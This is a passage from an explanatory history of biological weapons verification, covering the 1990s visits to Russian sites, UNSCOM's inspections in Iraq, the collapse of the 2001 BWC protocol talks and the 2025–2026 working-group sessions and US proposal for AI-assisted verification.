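By September 1992 Russia had admitted the Soviet programme, and Britain and the United States had complained that parts of it continued. Senior officials of the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September and issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia declared that it had stopped offensive research, dismantled its production lines, closed its test facilities and dissolved the defence ministry department in charge. It agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided visitors respected commercial secrets. The statement also provided for working groups on subjects such as biodefence, past programmes and the conversion of old plants. According to Kelly, only the plan for visits to non-military sites was put into practice, because the talks soon concentrated on the rules for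 visiting military ones.

The first event under the statement was a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute in November 1992. Senior Russian academics formed the commission and British and American officials attended as observers, but in practice the observers asked the questions while the commission watched. The commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper at the time. Both the inquiry and the institute's continuing work frustrated the observers.

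In October 1993 the British and American teams visited a veterinary virus institute at Pokrov and a chemical plant at Berdsk. In January 1994 they went to the plant at Omutninsk and returned to Obolensk. Their hosts got about a day's notice, or a weekend's when travel was difficult. Kelly thinks the short notice achieved little at these government sites, because the staff had clearly prepared.

How the two sides defined a site affected what the visitors could see. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors, and Pokrov had an associated research institute. The Russian side defined a site by each organisation's legal boundaries rather than by the layout of the buildings. It offered to open the neighbouring premises only if the visitors gave up another of the four sites they had chosen.

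The teams found evidence of biological work since the BWC entered into force at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk. The sites had large production halls strong enough to withstand an attack, rooms suited to weapons-filling lines, test chambers, and safety barriers far stricter than the current work required. A feed or pesticide factory has no obvious need for this combination. But Russia had already admitted the Soviet programme, so the harder question was whether it had ended, and buildings from the 1970s were weak evidence of what Russia intended in 1993.

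Kelly credits the process with some changes. Staff at Obolensk destroyed or dismantled some equipment, and Berdsk and Omutninsk changed part of their work. He could not tell how much of this the visits caused, because Russia's economic collapse was also pushing institutes to earn money from civilian products. Many of the directors who had run the secret work kept their posts. Overall, he judged that the visits had confirmed the defectors' accounts of these sites but had produced no "smoking gun".

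### Why the process ended

Russian teams visited three American sites in February 1994 and one in Britain in March. Two of the sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer. At Vigo, in Indiana, the Russians saw the remains of a wartime factory for growing anthrax and filling bombs, which had plainly been out of use since the 1940s. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit the Russians. Its reaction alarmed other American drug companies and later contributed to the US rejection of a verification protocol for the BWC. In Liverpool the Russians suspected Evans Medical of making anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War, but another agency had made it. With government advisers present, Evans gave the visitors wide access and showed them that the charge was wrong.

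Evans protected its business and cleared its name, but Pfizer came away opposed to inspecting private industry. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer commercially. Nobody seriously suspected either company, but both had less preparation than the Russian government institutes that had caused the dispute, so the inspections surprised them more.

Britain, the United States and Russia met in London in April 1994 and discussed "Rules of the Road" for later visits. The rules limited each visit to two days, kept parts of a location off limits and required both sides to agree on the objectives beforehand. Britain and the United States also gave a confidential account of their old weapons programmes, but Russia did not reciprocate. Its presentation that October fell well short of what the other two had expected. They had wanted a full account because inspectors who do not know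 what a plant once did cannot check that it has stopped.

The September 1992 statement had opened only non-military sites, and Russia never let the British and American teams into the defence ministry's institutes. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* offers one explanation. Many of the officers who had managed the Soviet programme went on to run Russia's biodefence work and the commission meant to oversee disarmament, so they had reason to shield their institutes from Yeltsin's government as well as from foreigners. Secrecy about lawful defence work could also explain some of the refusals.

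The negotiators also failed to agree on visits to sites in other former Soviet republics. The process had no deadline and no penalty for delay, and Western leaders wanted Russian cooperation on other matters that seemed easier to settle. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher. Nobody answered the letter, and the process ended.

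Kelly mainly regretted that reciprocity had turned an inquiry into one country's breach into an exchange of accusations. He accepted that it had at least kept the process going, since Russian officials needed it to persuade plant directors to admit foreigners. He also criticised managed access, the practice of letting inspectors in while hiding sensitive items. It depends on a cooperative host, and when a host abuses it, each restriction adds to the suspicion. Western experts who studied the findings later disagreed over whether the Russian programme was active, dormant or beyond revival, partly because they filled gaps in the evidence with different intelligence.

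### UNSCOM and the Al Hakam plant

UNSCOM's authority came from Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991, not from the BWC. Iraq had signed the treaty in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after the resolution invited it to, so it was not yet a party when it made its weapons. The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its biological weapons and related plants and accept their destruction. UNSCOM could also inspect undeclared sites. The embargo on Iraqi oil exports would stay until the Security Council agreed that Iraq had met the disarmament terms.

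Iraq at first denied having biological weapons, then admitted to a small military research programme in August 1991. Inspectors soon visited Al Hakam, a remote and heavily guarded plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad. Iraqi officials said it made single-cell protein, microbes grown as animal feed. The explanation was plausible because Soviet industry made such feed too. The buildings stood unusually far apart, as if to limit damage from bombing, but a country that had just fought two wars might have protected an ordinary factory that way. UNSCOM therefore had only a suspicion, and the plant stayed open for years.

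The inspectors made more progress when they examined what Iraq had bought. Growth medium is a nutrient mixture that laboratories and factories use to grow bacteria. Hospitals use it to diagnose infections, so possessing it does not prove that a country is making weapons. UNSCOM gathered information from foreign suppliers and governments about Iraq's orders, asked Iraq what it had done with the material, counted what remained in its stores, and compared the total with what the country's hospitals could use.

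Iraq imported about 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium in 1988, but its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate the 1988 imports would have lasted nearly two centuries, though the medium keeps for only a few years. UNSCOM could account for about 22 tonnes and reported in April 1995 that about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraqi officials answered that the health ministry had ordered too much by mistake and that rioters had destroyed supplies sent to provincial stores after the war. The packaging did not support this explanation, since much of the medium had arrived in large drums, while hospital laboratories buy small packs because the medium soon spoils once a container is opened.

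Accounting for materials applies the BWC's own test of quantity, although the treaty did not govern this case. It also makes an innocent explanation harder to give. A state can easily name an innocent use for a fermenter, but few civilian activities could have consumed 17 tonnes of growth medium. Any explanation from Iraq also had to match invoices it did not control.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, but it denied putting them into weapons. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials expected him to talk, and within days they conceded that they had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. They also took UNSCOM to a farm where they said Kamel had hidden hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. The documents covered all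 of Iraq's weapons programmes and contained relatively little about the biological one, but they supported the new admissions. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

Kelly, who also advised UNSCOM, writes that Iraq and Russia both denied everything until an important defector gave a credible account. But Iraq admitted production five weeks before Kamel fled, when the missing growth medium was already the main subject of dispute. His flight then led Iraq to admit that it had weapons too.

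In 1997, inspectors found a confidential document in an Iraqi ministry about the purchase of a 5,000-litre fermenter. According to Issues in Science and Technology, an official Russian delegation had agreed to the sale in July 1995, the month in which Iraq admitted its production. Iraq again said the purpose was animal feed. It is not known whether Russia delivered the fermenter. The order might have looked harmless elsewhere, but it raised further questions because Iraq had already used this cover story for weapons.

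The method also had a serious weakness, because inspectors could not tell from a shortfall what had become of the missing material. Iraq's missing growth medium was poor evidence that weapons remained, even though it was sound evidence of past production. Iraq said that it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 but could not prove this to UNSCOM's satisfaction. British and American officials later cited the unexplained quantities to argue that Iraq still had weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpile and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological weapons in the early 1990s.

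### Which difference mattered most

The two sets of inspections differed in several ways at once:

| | Russia, 1991–94 | Iraq, 1991–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Consent of the inspected state, with return visits | Binding Security Council resolution |
| Access | Selected non-military sites, with parts closed | Declared sites and others that UNSCOM chose |
| Records | Almost none | Foreign sales records, then Iraqi documents |
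| Pressure | Private diplomacy | Embargo tied to disarmament |
| Insiders | Two senior defectors, before or during the process | One senior defector, after the first admission |

Access was probably not decisive, since UNSCOM had far wider rights than the teams in Russia and still needed nearly four years after seeing Al Hakam to obtain an admission. Insiders in Russia helped a great deal by telling the visitors what to look for, but the visitors could not make the Russian government confirm what they had heard. Sanctions gave Iraq a reason to settle the dispute but did not work by themselves, since Iraq kept up its denials through several years of them.

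Import records did the most to discredit Iraq's civilian explanation, but similar records might not have worked in Russia. Iraq was a small consumer that bought growth medium from abroad, so 39 tonnes stood out. Biopreparat supplied a huge country with vaccines and antibiotics, and a few tonnes could have gone unnoticed amid that lawful demand. Russia also had its own industry, so there were fewer foreign invoices to compare with its declarations.

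UNSCOM's mandate seems to have mattered most, because its other advantages depended on it. Under Resolution 687 UNSCOM could keep returning until the figures agreed, without letting Iraq tour American factories in exchange. Russia could narrow the rules at every meeting, and the talks could lapse. Two cases are too few to isolate a single cause, and the mandate depended on Iraq's defeat in war. No coalition could have imposed similar terms on Russia, which had nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. Kelly thought it very unlikely that anyone could set up even a remotely similar system there.

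### The current American finding on Russia

Less formal contacts continued after the trilateral process ended. In the 1990s Western governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. These projects let American scientists into once-secret laboratories and built some confidence, though Kelly notes that they seldom revealed much about the past. However, BWPP records that in August and September 2002 Russia refused to let a delegation from the US Congress visit one of the former weapons sites, although the United States had spent millions of dollars on security and retraining.

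American judgments have since become firmer. In 2018 and 2019 the State Department said only that it could not conclude that Russia had met its Article II duty to destroy or convert the old programme, according to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. By 2021 the department was stating that Russia "maintains an offensive BW [biological weapons] program" and was breaking Articles I and II, according to a bill in the US Congress that quotes it.

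The US State Department (2025) repeated the stronger finding in its compliance report of April 2025, which covers 2024. It judges that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and can now produce and use biological agents for a range of military purposes. The public evidence consists mainly of three points:

- Russia is spending millions of dollars on renovating a defence ministry institute at Sergiyev Posad, formerly Zagorsk, where Soviet scientists developed viruses as weapons.
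- The main military institutes remain closed to outsiders.
- Russia's yearly declarations report "nothing new to declare" on biodefence research and give an incomplete account of the Soviet programme.

Each point justifies suspicion, but all three could also fit a secretive biodefence programme in old buildings. The department says more information may be available at a higher level of classification, so other governments and the public cannot judge how strong the rest of its case is. The department also says Russia has never revealed any of its defence ministry sites in its declarations. This can be true only of declarations made after the Soviet Union ended, because Soviet officials listed the Sverdlovsk institute in the 1980s.

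Russia denies having a stockpile of biological weapons or illegally developing or producing them, according to NTI. American and Russian officials held no talks on the question in 2024, but the United States imposed sanctions that year on Russian government bodies and companies that it linked to chemical and biological weapons.

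## The failed verification protocol of 2001 and the talks since

While British and American teams were still visiting Russian institutes, BWC members began their most serious attempt to give the treaty its own inspectors. From 1995 to 2001 they negotiated a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories and let foreign visitors into them. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and announced that no change to it would help. American officials argued that inspections of this kind could not verify a ban on biological weapons. Other governments had made demands that neither Washington nor its allies could accept. Participants have disagreed ever since about whether the task was impossible or too many governments did not want it done.

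### From VEREX to the Ad Hoc Group

Several governments wanted to open negotiations at the treaty's review conference in 1991, but the United States blocked them. Kenneth Ward (2004), deputy head of the American delegation to the later negotiations until February 2001, explains in *The BWC Protocol* that American officials thought compliance was extremely hard to verify, and impossible for an international body. As a compromise, the conference set up a group of government scientists, VEREX, to study possible verification measures.

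VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat. Its members examined 21 measures, such as monitoring scientific publications, comparing declarations, inspecting sites and taking samples. They concluded that no single measure would show whether a state was complying, but that combining some of them could strengthen the treaty. Ward calls these results vague and inconclusive. Still, they kept the idea of a protocol alive until American policy changed.

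The change came with President Clinton. His officials shared their predecessors' doubts about verification, but they thought that a protocol could still deter cheating by making biological work more open. The discoveries in Russia and Iraq had alarmed many governments, and the newly completed Chemical Weapons Convention offered a model. In September 1994 a special conference in Geneva created the Ad Hoc Group and instructed it to draft a binding agreement on four subjects:

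- Measures to promote compliance, which the United States, its European allies, Canada, Australia and Japan wanted most.
- Stronger confidence-building measures, the yearly declarations that members already exchanged.
- Definitions of terms and "objective criteria". Russia demanded this as its price for agreeing to negotiate.
- Measures to carry out Article X, on peaceful cooperation. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of developing countries that worked with China in these talks, insisted on this.

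The group could decide only by consensus, so any government could block the parts others wanted until it got the parts it wanted. Ward thinks this mandate doomed the talks from the start.

Western governments also disagreed among themselves. The European Union wanted to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, with broad declarations, random inspections to check them and a large organisation. Some American officials agreed, but others wanted a modest protocol with few declarations, a small staff and a strong right to investigate suspected breaches. The American position moved slowly towards the European one between 1995 and 2000, but the allies never settled on a common design.

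### What the chairman's text provided

By the spring of 2001 the group's draft, known as the rolling text, ran to 343 pages, with square brackets around the many disputed passages. On 30 March Tóth, who also chaired the Ad Hoc Group, presented a 218-page compromise to replace it, known as the "composite text". The new text contained three main instruments.

The 2001 draft protocol would have required each state to declare its biodefence work and certain kinds of site every year, including vaccine plants, laboratories with very high containment, and places that worked with microbes on an agreed list.

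The second was a system of visits. A new international organisation, which delegates nicknamed the OPBW after its chemical counterpart, would have sent small teams to randomly chosen declared sites, without anyone having to accuse the host. If a declaration seemed incomplete or odd, other parties could have asked for an explanation, and a visit might have followed. Hosts could have shielded commercial and military secrets.

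The third instrument was the investigation, which any party could request only if it suspected a breach. A request could concern a suspected site, an alleged attack or an unusual outbreak of disease. An executive council of member states would then decide. For a suspected site, a majority of the council had to vote in favour before inspectors could set out. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are easier to start, because they go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop them.

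The random visits would have resembled the trilateral visits to Russia more than UNSCOM's work in Iraq, since the host would have known visitors were coming and controlled much of what they saw. Unlike the trilateral visits, they would not have required a new political agreement each time. Outbreak investigations would have been a larger change. When the 1979 outbreak occurred in Sverdlovsk, no state had a right to send doctors there, and Meselson's team did not arrive until 1992.

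### The American objections and the replies

Ambassador Donald Mahley set out the American case against the protocol in a speech to the Ad Hoc Group, published in full as USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). Over the previous two days, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had supported the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision, according to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002). Graham Pearson had run Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory at Porton Down before moving to the University of Bradford, so he knew the work that Mahley wanted to protect. In a first evaluation, published in August 2001, he and his co-authors called the rejection a huge mistake and found that several American objections had no basis in the text. They returned to the argument after John Bolton,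 an under secretary of state, repeated and sharpened the American case in November.

Mahley first estimated that the United States alone had thousands, and perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities relevant to the treaty. He said there were so many, and they changed so often, that no list could be complete or stay up to date. Almost any biological facility of some size could be diverted to weapons work, so a protocol that covered only certain categories would leave out most of the places a violator might use.

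Pearson and his colleagues presented the protocol as an additional tool and did not claim that it would find everything. It would also have required each state to set up a national authority and make work on biological weapons a crime. The Soviet case suggests that the categories were better chosen than Mahley allowed, because Biopreparat used vaccine plants and high-containment laboratories, the kinds of site that states would have had to declare. A small programme could have avoided the categories more easily. Ward argues that equipment in a single room could now make a militarily useful quantity, and that a state no longer needs a stockpile because it can take over lawful factories once it decides to use weapons. The objection is therefore much stronger against small or dormant programmes than against one that employs tens of thousands of people.

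Mahley next objected that visits would reveal little. He argued that visitors would see a random sample of sites from an incomplete list, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. Even at a guilty site, they would have almost no chance of noticing anything useful. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible, and Mahley said that even these would not produce "useful, accurate, or complete information". He gave no trial results to support this.

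The visits to Russia partly bear him out, since the teams left convinced of a breach but unable to prove it. However, Pearson and his colleagues were defending a system that included more than visits. A state would also have had to make a declaration, answer questions about gaps and contradictions in it, and possibly face an investigation. They thought this would make it much harder for a government to ignore its commitments. UNSCOM's experience partly supports this, because inspectors found that Iraq's account did not match records of its purchases. The protocol would have required declarations, but it would not have given inspectors UNSCOM's access to foreign sales records or its power to keep returning.

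Mahley also denied that such a system would deter a violator. There is some evidence against him: in 1986 the Politburo planned to destroy its stockpile before foreign inspectors could arrive, although it also planned to continue the research.

Bolton went further in November and claimed that the protocol would have given violators a "safe harbor" by certifying them as compliant. Pearson and his colleagues replied that a violator would probably refuse to join, because joining would increase its risk of exposure. This answers Bolton only in part, because if violators stayed out, inspectors would have visited mainly compliant states, although other governments could have learned something from a refusal. Their better reply was that Bolton's complaint applied equally to the BWC itself, which violators had joined and which the United States still supported.

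### The comparison with chemical weapons

Many supporters of the protocol took the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model, which Mahley considered their basic error. Chemical weapons are also dual-use, because their immediate ingredients have commercial uses. But for economic reasons companies make those ingredients in a limited number of factories, and corrosive and toxic substances require recognisable equipment. Negotiators could therefore require states to declare all these factories and open them to regular inspection, and any undeclared factory would be suspicious. There is no comparable list of biological facilities, and an organisation able to visit every relevant laboratory would have needed more skilled staff than any government was willing to pay for.

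Most specialists would accept this description, but its implications are less clear because the chairman's text did not propose to visit every site. Tax authorities audit only a small fraction of returns and still discourage some fraud, but they can choose suspicious returns and check them against bank records. The protocol's routine visits would have been random. Whether a weaker system was worth having depended on what its supporters expected of it. The group's mandate was to strengthen the convention, and Clinton's officials had hoped openness would act as a deterrent. Mahley judged the text mainly by how well it could uncover illegal activity.

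### Biodefence and commercial secrets

Mahley argued that the United States had the most to lose from declarations because its biodefence programme was the largest that any participant had described. Full declarations might show an enemy which attacks the country could not yet withstand. Exemptions would protect that information but would also let a violator hide prohibited work. He concluded that no wording could solve both problems.

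Companies faced a similar difficulty. A factory's capacity can reveal how large a market its owner expects, and the layout of ordinary equipment can show a competitor how the owner saves money. Managers might have to cover up so much that visitors would become suspicious. Rival companies or hostile governments could then spread false accusations, which the company could disprove only by revealing what it wanted to protect.

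Mahley thus claimed that visits would teach foreigners too little about weapons while revealing too much about everything else. Both claims can be true, because an inspector may learn how efficiently a plant grows microbes without learning what its government means to do with them. It is unclear how much harm the visits would have done. Pfizer had complained bitterly about the Russian visit of 1994, while Evans Medical had let visitors in and cleared itself of suspicion. Britain, which also had an important drug industry and a biodefence laboratory with secrets to protect, supported the protocol along with the rest of the European Union. The American exposure was greater, but Mahley gave no example of a secret that the safeguards in the text would have failed to protect.

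He also said that parts of the text conflicted with conditions the US Senate would require before approving any treaty, though he did not specify those conditions in the speech. He rejected proposals to dissolve existing export controls, telling the group that the BWC was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty".

### What Russia and the non-aligned states wanted

Ward believes the protocol would have failed even if Mahley had stayed silent. The United States suspected Russia, China and Iran of breaking the treaty they were helping to strengthen, and Ward thinks Russia at least was trying to protect an illegal programme.

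At the Ad Hoc Group's second session, in July 1995, Russia proposed definitions for more than a dozen terms in the convention, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". A Canadian delegate sarcastically asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted to set threshold quantities. A facility holding less than the threshold of a given microbe would count as compliant, and one holding more would be suspect. A weapons programme could therefore have claimed to be lawful by keeping its stocks small, although under the general purpose criterion even a small stock is illegal if a state keeps it for weapons.

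Russia first wanted only the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, to authorise investigations. It later proposed a long review by experts and member states, but would have barred evidence from defectors. That would have excluded the testimony of Pasechnik and Alibek, without which Western governments would have known little about Biopreparat. Russia also opposed any investigation of suspicious outbreaks. When American delegates pointed out that this would leave no way to examine another outbreak like the one in Sverdlovsk, the Russian delegation answered that contaminated meat had caused that epidemic, although President Yeltsin had admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

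The non-aligned governments concentrated on trade and aid. They argued that rich countries had neglected Article X and proposed binding obligations to help finance laboratories and vaccine plants in developing countries. In 1999 they also proposed reducing the number of random visits whenever requests for technical assistance exceeded the planned number, which might have meant no random visits at all in a year with many requests.

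Iran, India, Pakistan and China led the effort to change export controls. Under their plan, a government would have had to license a sale of biological equipment whenever the buyer's government promised to use it peacefully. A state that was refused could have appealed to a panel of experts, whose majority decision would have bound the seller. The plan would also have abolished the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly wealthy countries that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological goods. The proposals addressed a real grievance, since a country denied equipment by the group had no independent body to appeal to. But the exporting government would have had to prove that the buyer was running an illegal programme, which might have meant revealing secret intelligence. If an earlier investigation had been inconclusive, the buyer could have claimed that the investigation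 proved its innocence.

Tóth's text left most of these demands out. It defined a biological weapon by repeating Article I and made only small concessions on threshold quantities. Ward describes the reaction at the next session, in April and May 2001:

| Government | Demands in spring 2001 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Real definitions and criteria, and no investigations of suspicious outbreaks |
| China | No investigations of suspicious outbreaks, and an end to "discriminatory" export controls |
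| Iran | A solution on transfers before any protocol, and compulsory consultations before any challenge investigation |
| India | Compulsory consultations and binding export guidelines |
| Pakistan | The same two demands as India, and a right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds |

On 4 May a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the rolling text. Ward takes this as proof that the chairman's attempt to force a conclusion had already failed.

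His account has some weaknesses. He left the delegation before the chairman's text appeared, so he relies on conference papers for the last months. He was also defending his government against a charge that it had wrecked the talks. His claims about Russian motives are inferences, though Russia's own proposals support them well. Most importantly, the widespread support for the text in July is hard to reconcile with a complete impasse in May. Both reports may be accurate, since it is easier to back a text as the basis for a decision than to accept every clause.

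Governments that intend to sign often hold out until the last week to win concessions. Ward himself notes that China and the more radical non-aligned states did so in the talks on chemical weapons and on the nuclear test ban, both of which produced treaties. A single government's objection did not always stop a treaty, either. When India blocked consensus on the test ban in 1996, the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. The BWC negotiators never learned which of the demands made in spring 2001 were final, because the United States withdrew before any other government had to choose between accepting the text and having no protocol.

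### Secret projects and a suspended conference

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant in the Nevada desert from commercial equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had altered, to test the American vaccine against it.

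American officials said all three projects were defensive and lawful. The anthrax project is the easiest to justify, since the treaty allows work to test a vaccine. The bomb is harder to justify because Article I contains no explicit exception for munitions built for defensive study, and some arms control specialists thought it violated the treaty. If an American inspector had found the same three projects in Russia, the United States would very probably have reported a breach.

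The Nevada plant supported Mahley's claim that a small facility is hard to detect, but the secrecy around it also supported his critics, who suspected that the United States wanted to avoid questions about its own work. The report appeared after the July decision and does not prove that the projects caused that decision, but it shows what Mahley might have meant by biodefence work too sensitive to declare.

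Later that month someone began posting anthrax spores to American news organisations and politicians, and five people died. President George W. Bush responded on 1 November by proposing ways to strengthen the treaty. He asked every party to criminalise work on biological weapons, secure dangerous microbes and adopt a code of conduct for scientists. He also suggested a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks and alleged attacks. Most of these measures would have left each government to supervise itself, and none would have created a permanent inspectorate.

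The treaty's fifth review conference opened in Geneva on 19 November. Bolton publicly accused several states, some of them members of the BWC, of having biological weapons programmes. A journalist asked him repeatedly why Washington did not pursue these accusations through the treaty's complaint procedures, which Cuba had used in 1997. Pearson and his colleagues report that he did not say whether it would. Their criticism is fair, since the United States was rejecting new procedures as useless while leaving the existing ones untried.

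On the last day, 7 December, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Many governments still hoped to revive the group, and the European Union had called its mandate essential. Delegates could not agree on a final document, so they suspended the conference for a year. When they met again in November 2002, they settled for yearly meetings on subjects close to those on Bush's list, such as national laws, the security of microbes and codes of conduct. Nobody formally abolished the Ad Hoc Group. Ward wrote in 2004 that the group and its mandate still existed in law, although it had not met since August 2001.

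### Technical limits and political choices

Some of the obstacles were technical, and negotiation could not have removed them. Visitors cannot see a state's purpose, dual-use equipment is common, and a complete list of relevant sites would be out of date as soon as it was finished. No treaty could honestly have promised to catch every violator, as Ward, Mahley and Clinton's officials agreed.

The Clinton and Bush administrations made much the same technical assessment but disagreed about what to do with an imperfect agreement. The Clinton administration thought verification unachievable and negotiated anyway. By 2000 it supported declarations by large producers and random visits to declared sites, according to Ward. The Bush administration adopted the opposite policy. Biotechnology had not changed enough in a few months to explain the difference. The new officials gave less weight to partial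 openness and more to the risk to American secrets.

The opposition to outbreak investigations is the clearest case of political refusal. These investigations do not, at least at first, require a list of sites or a judgment about what a fermenter is for. Meselson's team had already shown at Sverdlovsk that one could refute an official explanation, even years later, though it could not prove a breach. Mahley said that the visible effects of a weapons programme would be among the less ambiguous kinds of evidence, and he objected to attempts to restrict such investigations. Russia and China opposed the measure. China's motives are less clear than Russia's, as Ward concedes, but a state has little reason to block an inspection that cannot find anything.

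The American refusal was also partly a choice, because some officials in Washington had favoured a small protocol built around strong investigations. Such a protocol would have avoided most of Mahley's complaints about random visits to innocent companies. The United States did not propose it in July 2001. Russia would probably have rejected it, and the public would then have seen Russia end the talks instead.

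### The working group and the American offer of AI

Verification stayed off the formal agenda for two decades. In 2022 the ninth review conference created a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty, with compliance and verification among its seven subjects. The group had 60 working days over four years and also had to design two new bodies, one to advise on science and technology and one to promote cooperation under Article X. Like the Ad Hoc Group, it works by consensus.

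The United States made a new proposal outside the group. On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", as Foreign Policy Blogs' *At the U.N., Trump Proclaims Strong Will to Lead Global Fight* (2025) reported. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the declaration unexpected. It was also a striking change of language for a country that had rejected verification in 2001.

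Officials gave their fullest public presentation on 15 December, at a lunchtime event in Geneva led by Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control. The invitation, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), said only that AI and other technologies could potentially help implement, verify and enforce the treaty, and its first discussion question was what exactly AI is. The arms control blog The Trench had expected a concept note, a working paper or an official statement by then, and it titled its account *a very thin gruel indeed*. Richard Guthrie, who attends and reports on the BWC meetings for CBW Events, wrote that many aspects remained unresolved but took DiNanno's presence as a sign of serious political attention.

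Software could help with parts of the task. Few people read the yearly declarations, which arrive in several languages, and a program could compare them with scientific publications, trade records and satellite images. It could also speed up comparisons like the one UNSCOM made between Iraq's statements and foreign invoices, and might find a discrepancy that nobody had thought to look for. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* likewise predicts that AI will improve how members collect, compare and interpret information, but will not create a verification system they have not agreed to.

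Even an accurate computer program for finding weapons sites would still need inspectors. Suppose that it examines 20,000 laboratories and factories, ten of which belong to weapons programmes, and that it correctly flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the lawful sites. It would flag about 209 sites, and only about 4% of them would belong to weapons programmes. Somebody would have to visit the flagged sites to clear the lawful ones, and the treaty gives nobody that right. A real program would probably do worse, because it would have very few proven weapons programmes to learn from, and the largest of those was built to look like civilian industry.

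To trust the system, other governments would also need to know who had trained it, which records it used and whether its operator could adjust the results. If the best evidence came from American intelligence, they would face the same problem as with yellow rain, when officials asked them to accept conclusions without seeing the sources. A system that all members ran together on open records might avoid this, but they would first have to agree to share the records, which would reopen the old dispute over declarations.

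### Deadlock in December 2025 and the sessions of 2026

The working group had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, the treaty's fiftieth year in force, but its seventh session closed on 12 December without adopting a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). The yearly meeting of all members, due to begin the following Monday, opened and closed on the day of the American event on AI. Russia raised the same procedural objections as in the previous two years. After suspending the meeting for 90 minutes, the chair announced that it would deal only with procedure. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) records that about a dozen delegations spoke and none openly supported Russia.

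The group made more progress in 2026. At its February session delegates agreed that the next review conference should set up another group, open to all members, to discuss compliance and verification, but they could not agree on what it should discuss. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes two disputes. Some governments insisted that only legally binding measures could verify anything, while others wanted to combine binding and voluntary ones. The United States proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, which ban weapons and require states to destroy or convert old stocks. Many delegations resisted, some because they wanted to include Article X, as the non-aligned states had in the 1990s, and others because further articles also contain prohibitions.

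Both disputes returned in August. On the opening day of the session, American delegates again raised questions about the words "legally binding", and India asked that any verification arrangements treat all states equally. Several governments also withdrew support for passages that their own diplomats had accepted in private talks, which visibly annoyed the chairman, Frederico Meyer. A small group led by the Netherlands later borrowed wording from Article I to reach a compromise on what the verification talks might cover. By the end of the session, members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report.

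The figure measures text and is a poor guide to how close the governments are. Delegates accept each paragraph on the understanding that nothing binds them until they adopt the whole. The oldest disputes remain, including whether an importing country can challenge a refused export licence. CBW Events identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the general direction of the draft in recent sessions. The Iranian and Russian ministers met a week before the August session and announced closer cooperation on the BWC. The United States has also held out on particular points, including whether the European Union, which is not a party, may pay into a fund for cooperation. Once, the American and Iranian delegations both asked for more time on the same proposal about declarations, and Meyer joked that the meeting had at least produced agreement between them.

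The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the United Nations' *Session Program* schedules the last meeting for that Friday afternoon. The members' annual meeting follows from 14 to 16 December and must set dates for the 2027 review conference. An agreement in December would probably give the treaty a scientific advisory body and a mechanism for cooperation, but on verification it would lead only to more talks. Meyer has also warned that the 2027 conference must be able to put the decisions into effect at once, or they could wait until the next one, in 2032.

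Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he remained optimistic, but without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately begun to ask whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie, in his reflections for CBW Events, suggests using the Geneva Protocol of 1925. It has no equivalent of Article X, so governments would not have to bargain over trade before setting up investigations of alleged attacks. But it bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would not cover a programme like Biopreparat, whose weapons no state is known to have used in war.

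## Formal complaints by Cuba in 1997 and Russia in 2022

Members of the BWC could already complain about a suspected breach under Articles V and VI while diplomats were trying to add inspectors to the treaty. Only Cuba and Russia have used these formal procedures. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop pest from an aircraft, and in 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military work in Ukrainian laboratories. Most governments that gave an opinion rejected both charges, but no independent body investigated either.

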